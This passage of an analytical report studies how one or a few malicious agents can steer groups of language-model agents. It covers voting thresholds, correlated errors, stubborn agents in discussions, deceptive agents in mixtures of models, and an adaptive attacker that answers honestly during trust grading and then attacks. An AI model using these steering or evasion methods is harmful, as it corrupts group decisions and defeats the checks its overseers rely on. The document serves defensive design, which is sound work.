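| 101 | 51 | 16 (16%) | 29 (29%) |
| 1,001 | 501 | 51 (5%) | 205 (20%) |
| 10,001 | 5,001 | 164 (1.6%) | 1,789 (18%) |

This is consistent with the theorem of Mossel and colleagues, which assumes that voters draw their votes independently from the same distribution, that the rule treats all voters alike, and that every candidate keeps at least some fixed chance of winning as the group grows. The last assumption fails when honest voters lean one way, because the other side's chance shrinks towards zero. Mossel and colleagues note that electing such a candidate takes a coalition proportional to n.

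Whether adding agents makes the group safer depends on the attackers' share. If attackers hold 10% of the seats and p = 0.6, going from 101 agents to 1,001 reduces the error rate from 19% to 0.3%. But if they hold 20%, which is above the one-sixth threshold, the same increase raises the error rate from about 67% to 92%.

The lean also varies from one question to the next. *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems* (2018) models this by giving all voters the same probability u of voting yes, where u is itself random. In this model, a single vote's influence is on the order of 1/√n only if the votes are independent. If u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, every yes count from 0 to 91 among the other 91 agents is equally likely. A bloc of ten then wins only 55% of the time, because the vote is usually too lopsided for ten agents to change the result.

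That average is misleading if the attacker can choose the question. Eckhardt and Lee's θ(x) is the proportion of possible programmers who would get input x wrong, and it can be defined the same way for agents answering a question. Where it is near one-half, the square-root rule applies and ten malicious agents out of 101 win about 85% of the time. Where it is well above one-half, the attacker doesn't need any agents because the majority is already likely to be wrong. A designer should therefore not use the average accuracy of 60% or 90% to calculate how many attackers the group can resist on its hardest questions.

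### Voting in layers

Large groups of agents often work in teams, with each team passing one answer up to the next level. Suppose 81 agents vote in 27 teams of three. Their 27 answers go to nine second-level teams, whose nine answers go to three third-level teams, whose three answers go to a final majority vote. Controlling a vote at any of these four levels takes two of the three votes, so 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 well-placed agents can guarantee the final result. Controlling a single majority vote of all 81 agents would take 41.

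In general, n^0.63 of the n agents in such a structure can control the outcome, where the exponent is log 2/log 3. Each added level reduces the share needed by a third. However, the attackers must occupy the right seats. If 16 attackers occupy random seats and every honest agent is right, the attackers' chance of holding a winning set of seats is less than one in a billion.

Layers do not always weaken a vote. In *Collective Coin Flipping, Robust Voting Schemes and Minima of Banzhaf Values*, Ben-Or and Linial (1985) found voting schemes that are much more robust than majority voting, including repeated majorities of three. They studied how a group can produce a fair random bit when some members cheat, so honest votes in their setting are coin flips.

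We can see why by defining an agent's lean as its probability of voting yes minus its probability of voting no. A coin-flipper has a lean of 0, and an attacker who wants yes has a lean of 1. If three voters have leans x, y and z, their majority has a lean of (x + y + z − xyz)/2. A single attacker among coin-flippers therefore loses half its effect at each level and adds 1/16 to the final lean. If k attackers are placed as well as possible, they win with probability 1/2 + k/32.

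| Attackers among 81 agents | Chance of winning a single vote | Best chance in four layers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68% | 62.5% |
| 8 | 83% | 75% |
| 12 | 93% | 87.5% |
| 16 | 98% | 100% |

At this size, the layers help a little against small blocs, and they help more in larger groups. With 6,561 agents in eight layers, 81 attackers in the best positions win about 66% of the time, compared with 84% in a single vote.

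This advantage disappears when honest agents have useful information. If each is right 60% of the time, a single vote of 81 is wrong about 3% of the time and the layered vote about 10%, because each team passes on its decision but not how close its vote was. With eight attackers, the single vote is wrong about 22% of the time. In the layered vote, eight well-placed attackers can control one of the three final votes, making the group wrong about 35% of the time. Layers may suit a group that needs a random choice, but when the group reviews requests, they make wrong decisions more likely, with or without attackers.

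### The limits for any one-round rule

Mathematicians have shown that some voting rules resist small coalitions better than majority voting does, but not by much. For every evenly balanced yes/no rule, if the group is large enough and the other voters flip coins, some coalition that is a tiny share of the group can nearly always get the outcome it wants.

A voting rule is balanced if yes and no are equally likely when every voter flips a coin. Kahn, Kalai and Linial's *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions* proves that every balanced rule with n voters has a coalition of n·ω(n)/log n voters that can force a yes with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows. Here ω(n) can be any function that grows without limit, however slowly. A coalition of the same size, possibly a different one, can force a no in the same sense.

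The proof starts with the *influence* of a single voter, which is the probability that the outcome still depends on that voter after everyone else has voted. Kahn and colleagues proved that every balanced rule for n voters has a voter whose influence is at least a constant times (log n)/n, which is more than the 1/n that follows from simpler arguments.

A coalition then forms one voter at a time. Suppose that changing a vote from no to yes never turns the result from yes to no. Fixing the most influential voter at yes raises the probability of a yes by half that voter's influence, so the probability of a no falls by a fraction of order (log n)/n. The same argument then applies to the remaining voters. After a constant times n/log n steps, the probability of a no is below any small level chosen in advance. For that probability to approach zero as n grows, the coalition needs the extra factor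 ω(n).

Ajtai and Linial (1993), in *The influence of large coalitions*, showed that this limit is nearly the best possible. They proved that a rule exists that resists every coalition up to a constant times n/log² n. Ivanov and Viola (2024), in *Resilient functions*, describe how this kind of rule works:

1. Divide the voters into small groups of roughly log n members each.
2. Count the division as passed if at least one of its groups votes yes unanimously.
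3. Repeat this with many different divisions of the same voters.
4. Answer yes only if every division passes.

The divisions mix the voters so that a small coalition rarely has many members in the same group and therefore rarely decides whether a group is unanimous. Ajtai and Linial used random divisions and proved only that good ones exist. *Explicit resilient functions matching Ajtai-Linial* (Meka, 2015) gave a version that a computer can construct efficiently. Ivanov and Viola simplified that version and brought the two outcomes closer to equally likely.

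Nobody knows whether the true limit is n/log n, n/log² n or something in between. *Improved Bounds for Coin Flipping, Leader Election, and Random Selection* (Chattopadhyay, Ringach and colleagues, 2025) calls this a major question in the mathematics of yes/no functions.

The difference in growth rates hardly matters for panels of ordinary size. The results don't specify constant factors, but with natural logarithms and all constants set to one, n/log² n exceeds the n^0.63 of layered majorities only beyond about two million voters. A designer with nine or 101 agents should directly calculate how many are needed to swing the vote.

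### What happens when the assumptions change

Kahn and colleagues' theorem assumes that each honest vote is an independent bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, that there is only one round of voting, and that the coalition votes after seeing the other votes. Later work has relaxed most of these assumptions.

*Biasing Boolean Functions and Collective Coin-Flipping Protocols over Arbitrary Product Distributions* (Filmus, Hatami and colleagues, 2019) lets each of n voters have a different probability of voting yes. A coalition of order n log log n/log n can still force at least one of the two outcomes, but not necessarily the one it wants. One of the paper's examples amounts to a veto rule. Suppose 100 reviewers each object to a request with probability 0.01, and one objection blocks it. The request passes 37% of the time. Any single reviewer can block it with certainty, but five colluding reviewers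 who want it to pass raise its chances only to 38%.

This also explains why the theorem doesn't contradict the proportional rule for honest agents that are right more often than not. When 10,001 agents are each right 60% of the time, a small coalition can force only the right answer, which would have won anyway.

Agents often return a score or a written verdict, so a voting rule could use much more than one bit from each agent. A 1992 paper claimed that small coalitions could still force either outcome, but Ehud Friedgut noticed that an example in the same paper disproved this. He later conjectured that a small coalition can always force at least one outcome.

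Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani (2026), in *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions*, proved this with a coalition of order n/√log n, whatever the length of the votes. Their proof fixes voters at "no" as long as fixing another one makes a "no" result sufficiently more likely. Either the result becomes almost certainly "no", or the process stops because none of the remaining voters can make enough difference. In the second case, a coalition of at most √n voters can force a "yes".

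*Small Influential Coalitions in [0,1]ⁿ via the Junta Theorem* (Friedgut, 2026) reduced the required coalition size to order n/log n for any fixed probability of success. Asking agents for detailed scores instead of yes-or-no answers therefore doesn't avoid this limit. ChatGPT-6 Astra produced the proof after Friedgut suggested which tools to use.

Extra rounds help because the coalition must commit to its early votes before seeing the later ones. Chattopadhyay and colleagues constructed a two-round method of producing a random bit that resists a coalition of order n/(log n · (log log n)²), which is larger than Ajtai and Linial's one-round rule can resist. With longer messages and a slowly growing number of rounds, known methods tolerate any fixed share of attackers below one-half. No method tolerates half or more, regardless of the number of rounds. These methods only produce a fair random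 bit, so they don't ensure that a group answers a question correctly.

**Attackers who choose as they go.** The more elaborate rules above assume that the attacker picks the agents in advance. If the attacker can instead corrupt voters after seeing some of the messages, majority voting still tolerates on the order of √n corrupted voters, as Goldwasser, Kalai and Park describe in *Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited*. Lichtenstein, Linial and Saks proved that no method in which each voter sends a single bit does better. Kalai, Komargodski and Raz, in *A Lower Bound for Adaptively-Secure Collective Coin-Flipping Protocols*, strengthened the case that majority voting is close to the best possible against such an attacker. This may be the more realistic threat for language-model agents, since one malicious document can compromise an agent partway through its work.

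### Four copies and one malicious agent

All these calculations assume that the honest votes are independent, or at least independent given the question. Agents that share a model can violate this assumption and reduce the number of attackers needed to one. Suppose nine agents vote, five votes decide, and four honest agents run the same model. On an input that the model gets wrong, those four all vote for the wrong answer, and one malicious agent can give it a majority even if the other four agents vote correctly.

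Suppose each honest agent is wrong on 5% of inputs, agents with the same model are wrong on the same inputs, and the others fail independently.

| | No malicious agent | One malicious agent |
|---|---|---|
| All honest agents fail independently | 0.003% wrong | 0.04% wrong |
| Four honest agents share a model | 1.1% wrong | 5.0% wrong |

In a panel with no shared model, three malicious agents would make the group wrong only 3.3% of the time, which is less often than one malicious agent would in a panel with a shared model. The 5% applies only to inputs that arrive by chance, not to inputs an attacker chooses.

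Counting faulty agents doesn't reveal this danger, because the panel has one Byzantine agent and a majority vote among nine should tolerate four. The effective number of votes, about 3.9 for the honest panel, doesn't reveal it either.

A better calculation accounts for how the honest agents would answer the particular input. If a wrong answer needs q votes and w honest agents would give that answer anyway, the attacker needs to take over only q − w of the agents that would have been right, or none if w is at least q. With unequal voting weights, the same subtraction applies to weights instead of numbers of agents.

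A designer can apply this to the tally of simultaneous errors from the independence test. Suppose that, out of 1,000 harmful requests, three received wrong approvals from at least five of the nine agents, and another 12 received them from exactly four. An attacker who controls no agents could get 0.3% of the requests approved, and one who can take over an agent that would have refused could get 1.5% approved. The steering number is one if the attacker can identify the 12 requests, and zero if the attacker can identify the other three.

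## How one persistent agent moves a group that discusses first

The calculations so far assume that agents vote without hearing one another, but many groups of language models exchange answers and reasons for several rounds before they decide. An attacker who controls one agent in such a group still has only one vote but can also change how the others vote. With five agents, an attacker must control three to be certain of winning a vote held without discussion, but controlling one can be enough if the agents talk first and the honest ones give enough weight to what they hear.

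An attacker doesn't need to break into the system to do this. In the idw press release *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), Samira Abedini of the German research centre CISPA gives the example of an open network where agents from several providers work together. One provider configures its agent to push the group's decision in the provider's favour. The agent doesn't change the other agents' instructions and sends the same kind of messages as they do, but it never stops arguing for one position.

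### Two models of how views change

Researchers describe these discussions with models that were first built for people. Give each agent a view between 0 and 1, which here is the probability it assigns to the wrong answer that the attacker wants. In the model that Morris DeGroot published in 1974, every agent replaces its view in each round with a weighted average of the group's views:

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ(t).

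Here xᵢ(t) is agent i's view after round t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight agent i gives to agent j's view. Each agent's weights add up to 1 and can include a weight on its own view. If every agent can influence every other, directly or through other agents, and each keeps some weight on its own current view, the group converges on a single view. With equal weights, that view is the average of the starting views, so in a group of five, each agent's starting view counts for a fifth of the result.

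Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen extended the model in 1990 so that agents can stay attached to the view they started with. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) apply this version to language models in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*. Their equation has three terms:

xᵢ(t + 1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)αᵢxᵢ(t) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ(t).

- The first term is the pull of the agent's starting view, sᵢ. The attachment γᵢ is 0 for an agent that lets go of its starting view and 1 for one that never moves.
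- The second is inertia. A high αᵢ means that the agent stays close to whatever it thought in the previous round.
- The third is the pull of the agent's peers, weighted by the attention it gives each of them.

When the discussion settles, each agent's view is the same from one round to the next. Solving the equation for that case gives a final view of (1 − ψ) times the agent's own starting view plus ψ times the weighted average of its peers' final views, where

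ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − α + γα).

This ψ is the agent's *susceptibility*. An agent with an attachment of 0.2 and no inertia has a susceptibility of 0.8, and raising its inertia to 0.5 lowers that to 0.67. But an agent with no attachment to its starting view has a susceptibility of 1 whatever its inertia, so it ends up with the same view whether it changes its mind slowly or quickly.

### Why one stubborn agent converts the rest

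Suppose each of five agents divides its attention equally among the other four. One is a *stubborn agent* that always assigns probability 1 to the wrong answer. The other four are honest, start at 0, and have no attachment or inertia. In each round, an honest agent gives a quarter of its attention to the attacker and three-quarters to the honest agents, who share its view x, so its new view is 1/4 + 3x/4. The distance between the honest agents and the attacker shrinks by a quarter every round. The honest agents reach 0.25 after one round, 0.58 after three and 0.94 after ten.

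In any connected group, an attacker can bring every agent to its view if it is the only agent with any attachment to its starting view. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) gives the general solution of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which each final view is a weighted average of all the starting views. The formula multiplies the weight on each agent's starting view by that agent's attachment to it, so the views of agents with no attachment get zero weight. Since the weights must add up to 1, the attacker's view gets all the weight. The attacker doesn't need a good reputation or a central position, which affect only how long the takeover takes.

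Honest agents with some attachment to their initial beliefs stop short of full conversion. If the four honest agents have an attachment of 0.2, and so a susceptibility of 0.8, and start out 90% sure of the right answer, their belief in the wrong answer rises from 0.10 to 0.28, 0.39, 0.45 and 0.49 over the first four rounds and passes one-half in the fifth. The group chooses the right answer by four votes to one if it votes after four rounds, but unanimously chooses the wrong answer if it votes after five. Fewer rounds protect the group in this example, but they leave honest agents less time to correct one another.

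### What the attacker's position is worth

In many systems, a coordinating agent exchanges messages with all the others, which don't talk to one another directly. Abedini and colleagues call this layout a star, with a hub and leaves, and compare it with a fully connected group. They calculate the attacker's share of the outcome, which is the weight of the attacker's starting view in the average of everyone's final views.

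To derive these shares, suppose the attacker holds the view 1 and every honest agent starts at 0. There are n agents, and an honest agent that also hears others gives the attacker a share w of its attention.

- If the attacker is the hub, each leaf hears nobody else and settles at ψ. The attacker's share is (1 + (n − 1)ψ)/n.
- In a fully connected group, every honest agent settles at the same view y, which satisfies y = ψ(w + (1 − w)y). This gives y = ψw/(1 − ψ(1 − w)) and a share of (1 + (n − 1)y)/n.
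- If the attacker is a leaf, the honest hub settles at h and the other leaves at ψh. Then h = ψw/(1 − ψ²(1 − w)), and the share is (1 + h + (n − 2)ψh)/n.

With five agents, a susceptibility of 0.8 and equal attention (w = 1/4), y is 0.5 and h is about 0.38. The table shows the resulting shares for this group and for larger ones.

| Attacker's position | Five agents | Twenty agents | Very many agents, equal attention | Very many agents, attacker keeps a quarter of the attention |
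|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fully connected | 0.60 | 0.215 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Leaf of a star | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.31 |

Adding agents reduces the influence of an attacker who has to compete for attention. It barely weakens an attacker at the hub, because each leaf still receives messages only from the hub. It also fails if the attacker's messages are long or forceful enough to keep a fixed share of every agent's attention as the group grows.

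A share of the average is not yet a steering number, since the average includes the attacker's own view and groups often decide by vote. In a two-way vote, an honest agent switches sides when its belief in the wrong answer passes one-half. If all honest agents start with confidence c in the right answer and everyone hears everyone, the model implies that they switch once stubborn attackers together hold more than

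(2c − 1)(1 − ψ)/ψ

of each honest agent's attention. For c = 0.9 and ψ = 0.8, that is 20%. One attacker in a group of five has 25%, and four in a group of twenty have 21%, so the steering numbers are one and four, compared with three and 11 in a secret vote. If the honest agents are only 60% confident, the threshold drops to 5%, and one attacker among twenty is enough. With c = 0.9 and a susceptibility of 0.5, the attackers would need 80% of the attention. They would reach an outright majority of the seats first, so discussion would not help them.

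### Testing the model on language-model groups

Abedini and colleagues tested these predictions on six models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B, MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3-235B and Ministral 3 14B. The groups answered 100 everyday-reasoning questions and 100 questions about which software tool suits a request. Each agent first answered alone, then read its neighbours' messages and revised its answer over ten rounds, reporting a probability for every option. The researchers prompted the attacker to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer as its own opinion and to rebut anyone who disagreed.

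The equation fitted the reported probabilities closely, accounting for 85% to 98% of their variation depending on the model and the questions. When Abedini and colleagues fitted it to the rounds up to the seventh and used it to predict the last three, it still accounted for 77% to 97%. The fit was loosest for Ministral, the smallest model.

The attacker succeeded when an honest agent started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. In groups of six, this happened 65% of the time with the attacker at the hub, 33% in a fully connected group and 24% with the attacker as a leaf. These rates are averages over models, questions and the honest agents' personalities, and they cover only questions that all the honest agents got right when no attacker was present.

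The ranking matches the theory, but the percentages don't test the formulas directly, because they measure how often answers changed, while the formulas give shares of an average belief. The prompts also included instructions for very agreeable agents to shift their beliefs by 70–80% whenever a peer gave reasons, and for very disagreeable ones to shift by at most 5%. This may have made the groups behave more like the equation. The experiment is good evidence that position and susceptibility matter, but weaker evidence of how susceptible a model is without such instructions.

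### Three ways to weaken the attacker

The formulas leave a designer three quantities to change: the number of honest agents, their susceptibility and the attention they give the attacker.

Going from four agents to eight generally reduced the attacker's success, most clearly when the attacker was not at the hub. But each added agent uses computing time in every round, and a fully connected group of eight has 28 pairs of agents exchanging messages, compared with six in a group of four.

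Prompts that made honest agents more stubborn and more persuasive also helped, except with Ministral, which remained highly vulnerable. But stubborn agents resist good arguments as well as bad ones, so a group of them may never agree. An honest agent that is stubborn and wrong also pulls the others towards its mistake, just as an attacker would.

Abedini and colleagues favour reducing trust in the attacker because this leaves honest agents free to learn from one another. Under their method, the system's owner occasionally inserts questions with known answers and grades the answer each agent gives before any discussion. The owner converts the grades into trust weights, prints each sender's weight next to its messages and tells the agents to follow the most trusted peers instead of a simple majority.

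One version sets the weights during a ten-question warm-up and then freezes them. An agent's weight is the square of its accuracy, so 80% accuracy gives a weight of 0.64. A second version starts every agent at 0.5 and updates the weights on a random fifth of the real questions. A third combines the warm-up with the later updates. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded against each version. The adaptive attacker answers correctly during the warm-up and starts attacking afterwards.

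| Attacker and defence | Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacker, no defence | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| Ordinary attacker, random updates | 35% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Ordinary attacker, warm-up | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Adaptive attacker, warm-up | 78% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 46% |
| Adaptive attacker, warm-up and random updates | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% |

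The warm-up cut an ordinary attacker's success rate by at least half for every model. Random updates alone helped four of the five models but made MiniMax worse, although the paper's text describes the improvement as consistent across models.

The adaptive attacker exploited the frozen weights. With GPT-OSS-120B, it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 9% for an ordinary attacker facing no defence. Continued updates undid much of this damage, but GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax were still easier to steer than without trust weights. An undefended group has no warm-up to exploit, so for these three models the combined defence was worse than no defence against this attacker.

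The grading also covers only first answers, so an agent that opens with the right answer and switches to the wrong one during the discussion would keep its full weight. An attacker who cares about a single type of decision could protect its weight by answering everything else honestly. The defence also needs questions whose answers the owner already knows. Those are easy to find for exam-style tests but harder to find for tasks such as reviewing unusual permission requests, where past cases may look nothing like the next one.

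### One deceptive agent in a mixture of models

A group can be highly susceptible because of how its designer divides the work. In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) studied such a case, a *mixture of agents*, which combines several models' answers in layers. Three agents respond to a question, three more read those responses and write their own, and a seventh reads the second set of responses and gives the final answer.

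In one test, the final agent had to answer questions about a long passage it couldn't see. The honest agents had the passage and the correct answer, and had to argue for that answer without stating it outright. With Llama-3.1-70B as the final agent, the group was right 97.4% of the time. Accuracy fell to 87.8% when one agent in the second layer argued for a wrong answer and against the right one, but only to 96.4% when that agent just argued for the wrong answer.

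The damage was much greater when each agent had only part of the passage. With Mixtral-8x22B as the final agent, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 44.3%, not far above the 37.9% that Mixtral scored without the passage or any help. Deleting the deceptive agent's message, along with the part of the passage it covered, raised accuracy by 45 percentage points, so the loss came more from deception than from missing information.

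The honest agents had no answer key on AlpacaEval, a test of general question answering. An AI judge preferred Llama-3.1-70B's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model 38.1% of the time when Llama worked alone and 49.2% of the time when it led a mixture of agents. Making one of the seven agents deceptive, a larger Llama-3.1-405B in the second layer, lowered the rate to 37.9% and erased the gain from using a mixture.

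Wolf and colleagues also tried several defences. The most effective one on the divided passages sorted the second layer's three messages into two clusters by similarity and discarded the smaller cluster, which restored accuracy to 82%. On AlpacaEval, the same method recovered the whole loss. It relies on the deceptive message differing from the other two, so two deceptive agents with similar messages could cause the honest message to be discarded, and a deceptive agent trained to write like the others might not stand out.

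### A representative that consults its peers

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler arrangement in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*. One representative agent reads a single round of answers from five peers and then decides. Zero to five of the peers are adversaries that all argue for the same wrong answer.

The table shows the representative's accuracy on two sets of questions. The first covers university-level science and engineering. The second asks about people of different races in situations that give too little information to answer, so the right answer is always "unknown". The peers ran the same model as the representative, except in the last row, where they ran GPT-4o.

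| Representative and questions | No adversaries | One | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, science and engineering | 53.8% | 51.0% | 47.8% | 41.2% | 29.3% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o, missing information | 99.0% | 98.9% | 98.7% | 88.2% | 47.4% | 23.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B, missing information | 92.8% | 92.8% | 91.9% | 80.4% | 46.5% | 0.7% |
| o4-mini, missing information | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.6% | 66.8% | 54.7% | 27.8% |

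Most representatives resisted one or two adversaries but gave in once adversaries were the majority. Reasoning before answering didn't prevent this, since o4-mini, a reasoning model, lost more accuracy than GPT-4o against three adversaries.

The harm also depended on which model played the adversaries. With three adversaries on a broad set of exam questions, Qwen2.5 7B was right 29.9% of the time against copies of itself and 22.6% against the larger Qwen2.5 14B. GPT-4o did less harm than Qwen2.5 14B, although it is usually the stronger model. Ko and colleagues attribute this to arguments being more persuasive between models of the same family. If they are right, building a group from similar models has a second disadvantage, in addition to their shared errors.

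Longer arguments also helped the adversaries. When a single adversary wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, accuracy with Qwen2.5 14B fell by about ten percentage points on questions whose text contained the answer. Appeals to expertise or logic swayed this model on exam questions but had little effect on the smaller Qwen2.5 7B. A more capable model may be easier to mislead with a good argument because it is better at following one.

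These results probably overstate how readily a representative conforms. It was instructed to choose the correct answer "based on the responses generated by other agents" and not to explain the reason, so a representative that sides with the majority is arguably following its instructions. The models are also old, so the effect sizes may not carry over to current ones.

The sudden drop at three adversaries is compatible with linear averaging, because an agent whose belief moves in proportion to its peers' views still changes its answer abruptly when one option overtakes another. The representative also hears each adversary only once. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a lone attacker gains most of its influence by repeating itself while the honest agents' beliefs drift, so a single exchange should be much safer than ten rounds.

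### Where the averaging model breaks down

DeGroot's model and the Friedkin–Johnsen model both update agents' confidence by averaging, so no agent can become more confident than the most confident agent was at the start. If three agents start out 30%, 40% and 50% confident in an answer, none can exceed 50%. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found that language models often exceed this limit. When groups of three agents diagnosed diseases from symptoms, confidence in the right diagnosis repeatedly rose above every agent's starting value.

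Pokharel and Dantu explain this by proposing that a model has a hidden anchor, an internal belief from its training that keeps pulling on its answers and can differ from its first answer. For Llama-3.1-70B, the equation with this anchor explained 44% of the variation in how views changed in discussions not used for fitting, compared with 4% for the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Adding the anchor made almost no difference for Qwen3-32B and made the predictions much worse for gpt-oss-20b.

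These figures are far below the 77% to 97% that Abedini and colleagues report for held-out rounds, partly because Pokharel and Dantu predict how much a view changes from one round to the next, while Abedini and colleagues predict the view itself. Views often change little between rounds, so a formula that predicted no change could do well at predicting the view itself. The Friedkin–Johnsen model is therefore better supported for predicting where a group under attack will end up than for predicting each step.

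A correct hidden anchor could protect a group by keeping agents resistant to the attacker however long the discussion lasts. But if several agents run the same model and its anchor is wrong, they could endanger the group by behaving like a bloc of stubborn agents, even though no attacker planted them.

Distorted messages can also mislead a group that has no attacker. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-4-Scout each distort beliefs in their own way when they put them into words for other agents. In groups that followed DeGroot's model, lopsided distortions built up over the rounds into a confident but wrong consensus. Groups whose agents stayed attached to their starting views avoided most of this error.

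Treating attention shares as fixed is another simplification. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model to discussions among agents running GPT-5.4 mini and found that influence changed from question to question, depending mainly on how confident an agent was compared with the others. A designer who measures average influence on test questions could therefore underestimate an attacker, who can claim complete certainty on the one question that matters. Linear averaging also has no tipping points, so it can't describe a large population that switches abruptly from one convention to another.

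### When discussion is worth the exposure

Bause and colleagues derive a condition for discussion to beat the best single agent. The combined benefit of having different agents excel at different questions and of averaging diverse views so that errors cancel must outweigh the loss from listening to the wrong agent. That loss is small if confident agents are usually right. An attacker who fakes confidence increases the loss, as does an honest agent that is overconfident when wrong.

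Measured gains from discussion are mixed, as Bause and colleagues acknowledge. In Ko and colleagues' study of representatives, GPT-4o answered 46.8% of the science and engineering questions correctly on its own and 53.8% after reading answers from five honest peers. It still did slightly better than alone when two of the five peers were adversaries, but worse when three were. Honest peers did not improve Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on these questions, so consulting them added risk without any benefit. The study compared consultation with answering alone, so it is unclear whether a simple majority vote of the same agents would have produced the same gain for GPT-4o.

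Discussion is most useful when agents hold different pieces of information, because a vote can't combine facts that are spread across voters. With the divided passages, the final agent improved from 37.9% to 92.8%, but a designer should expect a smaller gain because the honest agents knew the answers. The divided passages also show the danger, since an agent that alone holds a piece of the evidence can lie about it without being contradicted. Giving each piece to at least two agents would ensure that no agent is the only source for it.

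When all agents see the same material and choose from a fixed list of answers, a secret vote is the safer default. A group that needs discussion can collect a secret vote first with little extra work. If the discussion then reverses a clear majority, either an agent has made a good argument or a persistent agent has worn the others down. A person or a separate checker can read the messages before the decision takes effect.

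## When a committed minority or an early lead moves a large population

Five agents discussing a question can each hear all the others several times, but in a population of hundreds or thousands, an agent meets only a few others or sees a summary of their choices, such as a count of recommendations. A few persistent agents can still move such a population. In some models they must make up a fixed share of it, such as 10%, while in others a single agent is enough, given time. The result depends mainly on what it takes to make an ordinary agent switch.

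### The naming game

The *naming game* is a model of how a population settles on a shared word with nobody in charge. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, used a version with two words, A and B. Every agent keeps a list that contains A, B or both, and the game repeats these steps:

1. A random agent speaks to another random agent.
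2. The speaker says a word from its list, choosing at random if it has both.
3. If the listener already has that word, both agents delete the other word from their lists.
4. If the listener doesn't have it, the listener adds it.

At the start, everyone uses B except for a share p of committed agents, who always say A. An ordinary agent that hears A once has both words, but it drops A if it next hears B. It converts to A only if it hears A again before it hears B, which seldom happens when few agents say A.

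This need for repetition creates a threshold. Let s be the share of agents that have only A, including the committed ones. If the population settles into a stable mixture, Xie and colleagues' equations imply that a share s(1 − s) has both words and a share (1 − s)² has only B. They also require that

p = 2s(1 − 3s + s²) / (2 − s).

The right-hand side peaks at 0.098, when s is about 0.19. If more than 9.8% of agents are committed, no mixture is stable, and everyone ends up using A. With 5% committed, 89% of the population still has only B, about 5.5% has both, and less than 1% has converted. Just below the threshold, 65% still has only B, so the switch comes with little warning.

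These figures assume a very large population. A finite population eventually switches to A by chance even below the threshold, but the expected time grows exponentially with the number of agents, rather than logarithmically as it does above the threshold. A small population that runs for long enough can therefore switch with fewer than 10% of its agents committed to A.

The 10% figure also depends on the model's rules. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a review of such models, gives a range of 10% to 40% when individuals differ in how committed they are.

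### Populations with no threshold

In the *voter model*, an agent updates by copying the current choice of a random other agent, so one exposure is enough to convert it. Physicists call agents that never change their choice *zealots*. Suppose a share p of the population are zealots for A and nobody is a zealot for B. Ordinary agents copy A from one another as often as they copy B, on average, so those changes cancel out. Only copying from the zealots makes a lasting difference, and the expected share of agents using B after t rounds is its starting share multiplied by

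e^(−pt),

where a round gives each agent one update on average. With 10% zealots, the share using B halves in about seven rounds. With 1%, that takes 69 rounds, and with a single zealot among 10,000 agents it takes about 6,900. Since B can't return once nobody uses it, even one zealot wins in the end. The same thing happens in the Friedkin–Johnsen model when honest agents have no attachment to their starting views.

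A small share of informed members can also be enough to guide a moving group. In *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move*, Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2005) simulated animals that stay close to their neighbours and match their direction, with a few informed animals also favouring a direction of their own. Larger groups needed a smaller share of informed animals to guide them. The informed animals didn't need to know whether they were in the majority or whether any others were informed.

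The followers in that model have no preferred direction to give up. They resemble the coin-flipping voters of the square-root rule, where the share a bloc needs also shrinks as the group grows. In the naming game, by contrast, the other agents all start out using B and keep reinforcing that habit in one another, so the committed agents must overcome it. Agents choosing among suppliers they know nothing about are therefore probably easier to lead than agents that have already settled on one.

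### Conventions among people and language models

Centola, Becker and colleagues tested the idea on people in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They formed ten online groups of about 20 participants, who worked in pairs and tried to give the same name to a picture. After a group had settled on a name, confederates of the researchers pushed a different one. The confederates' share of the group ranged from roughly 15% to 35%. Minorities of about 25% or more consistently overturned the convention, while smaller ones failed. Ten groups are too few to locate the threshold precisely, and Centola and colleagues expected it to vary with the setting.

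In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a similar game with language models. In each interaction, two random agents each chose a name. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw its most recent interactions, usually the last five, but wasn't told that it belonged to a population. The agents still converged on a shared name without any committed minority, within about 15 rounds for every model except the oldest, Llama 2.

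When only two names were available, most populations favoured one of them, although agents with no memory chose both about equally often. The preference came from how the models responded to their histories, so testing each agent alone would have missed it. With the names Q and M, for example, a Llama 3.1 agent that had twice failed to match, playing M and then Q, chose M next 85% of the time. When it had played Q and then M, it chose Q next only 45% of the time.

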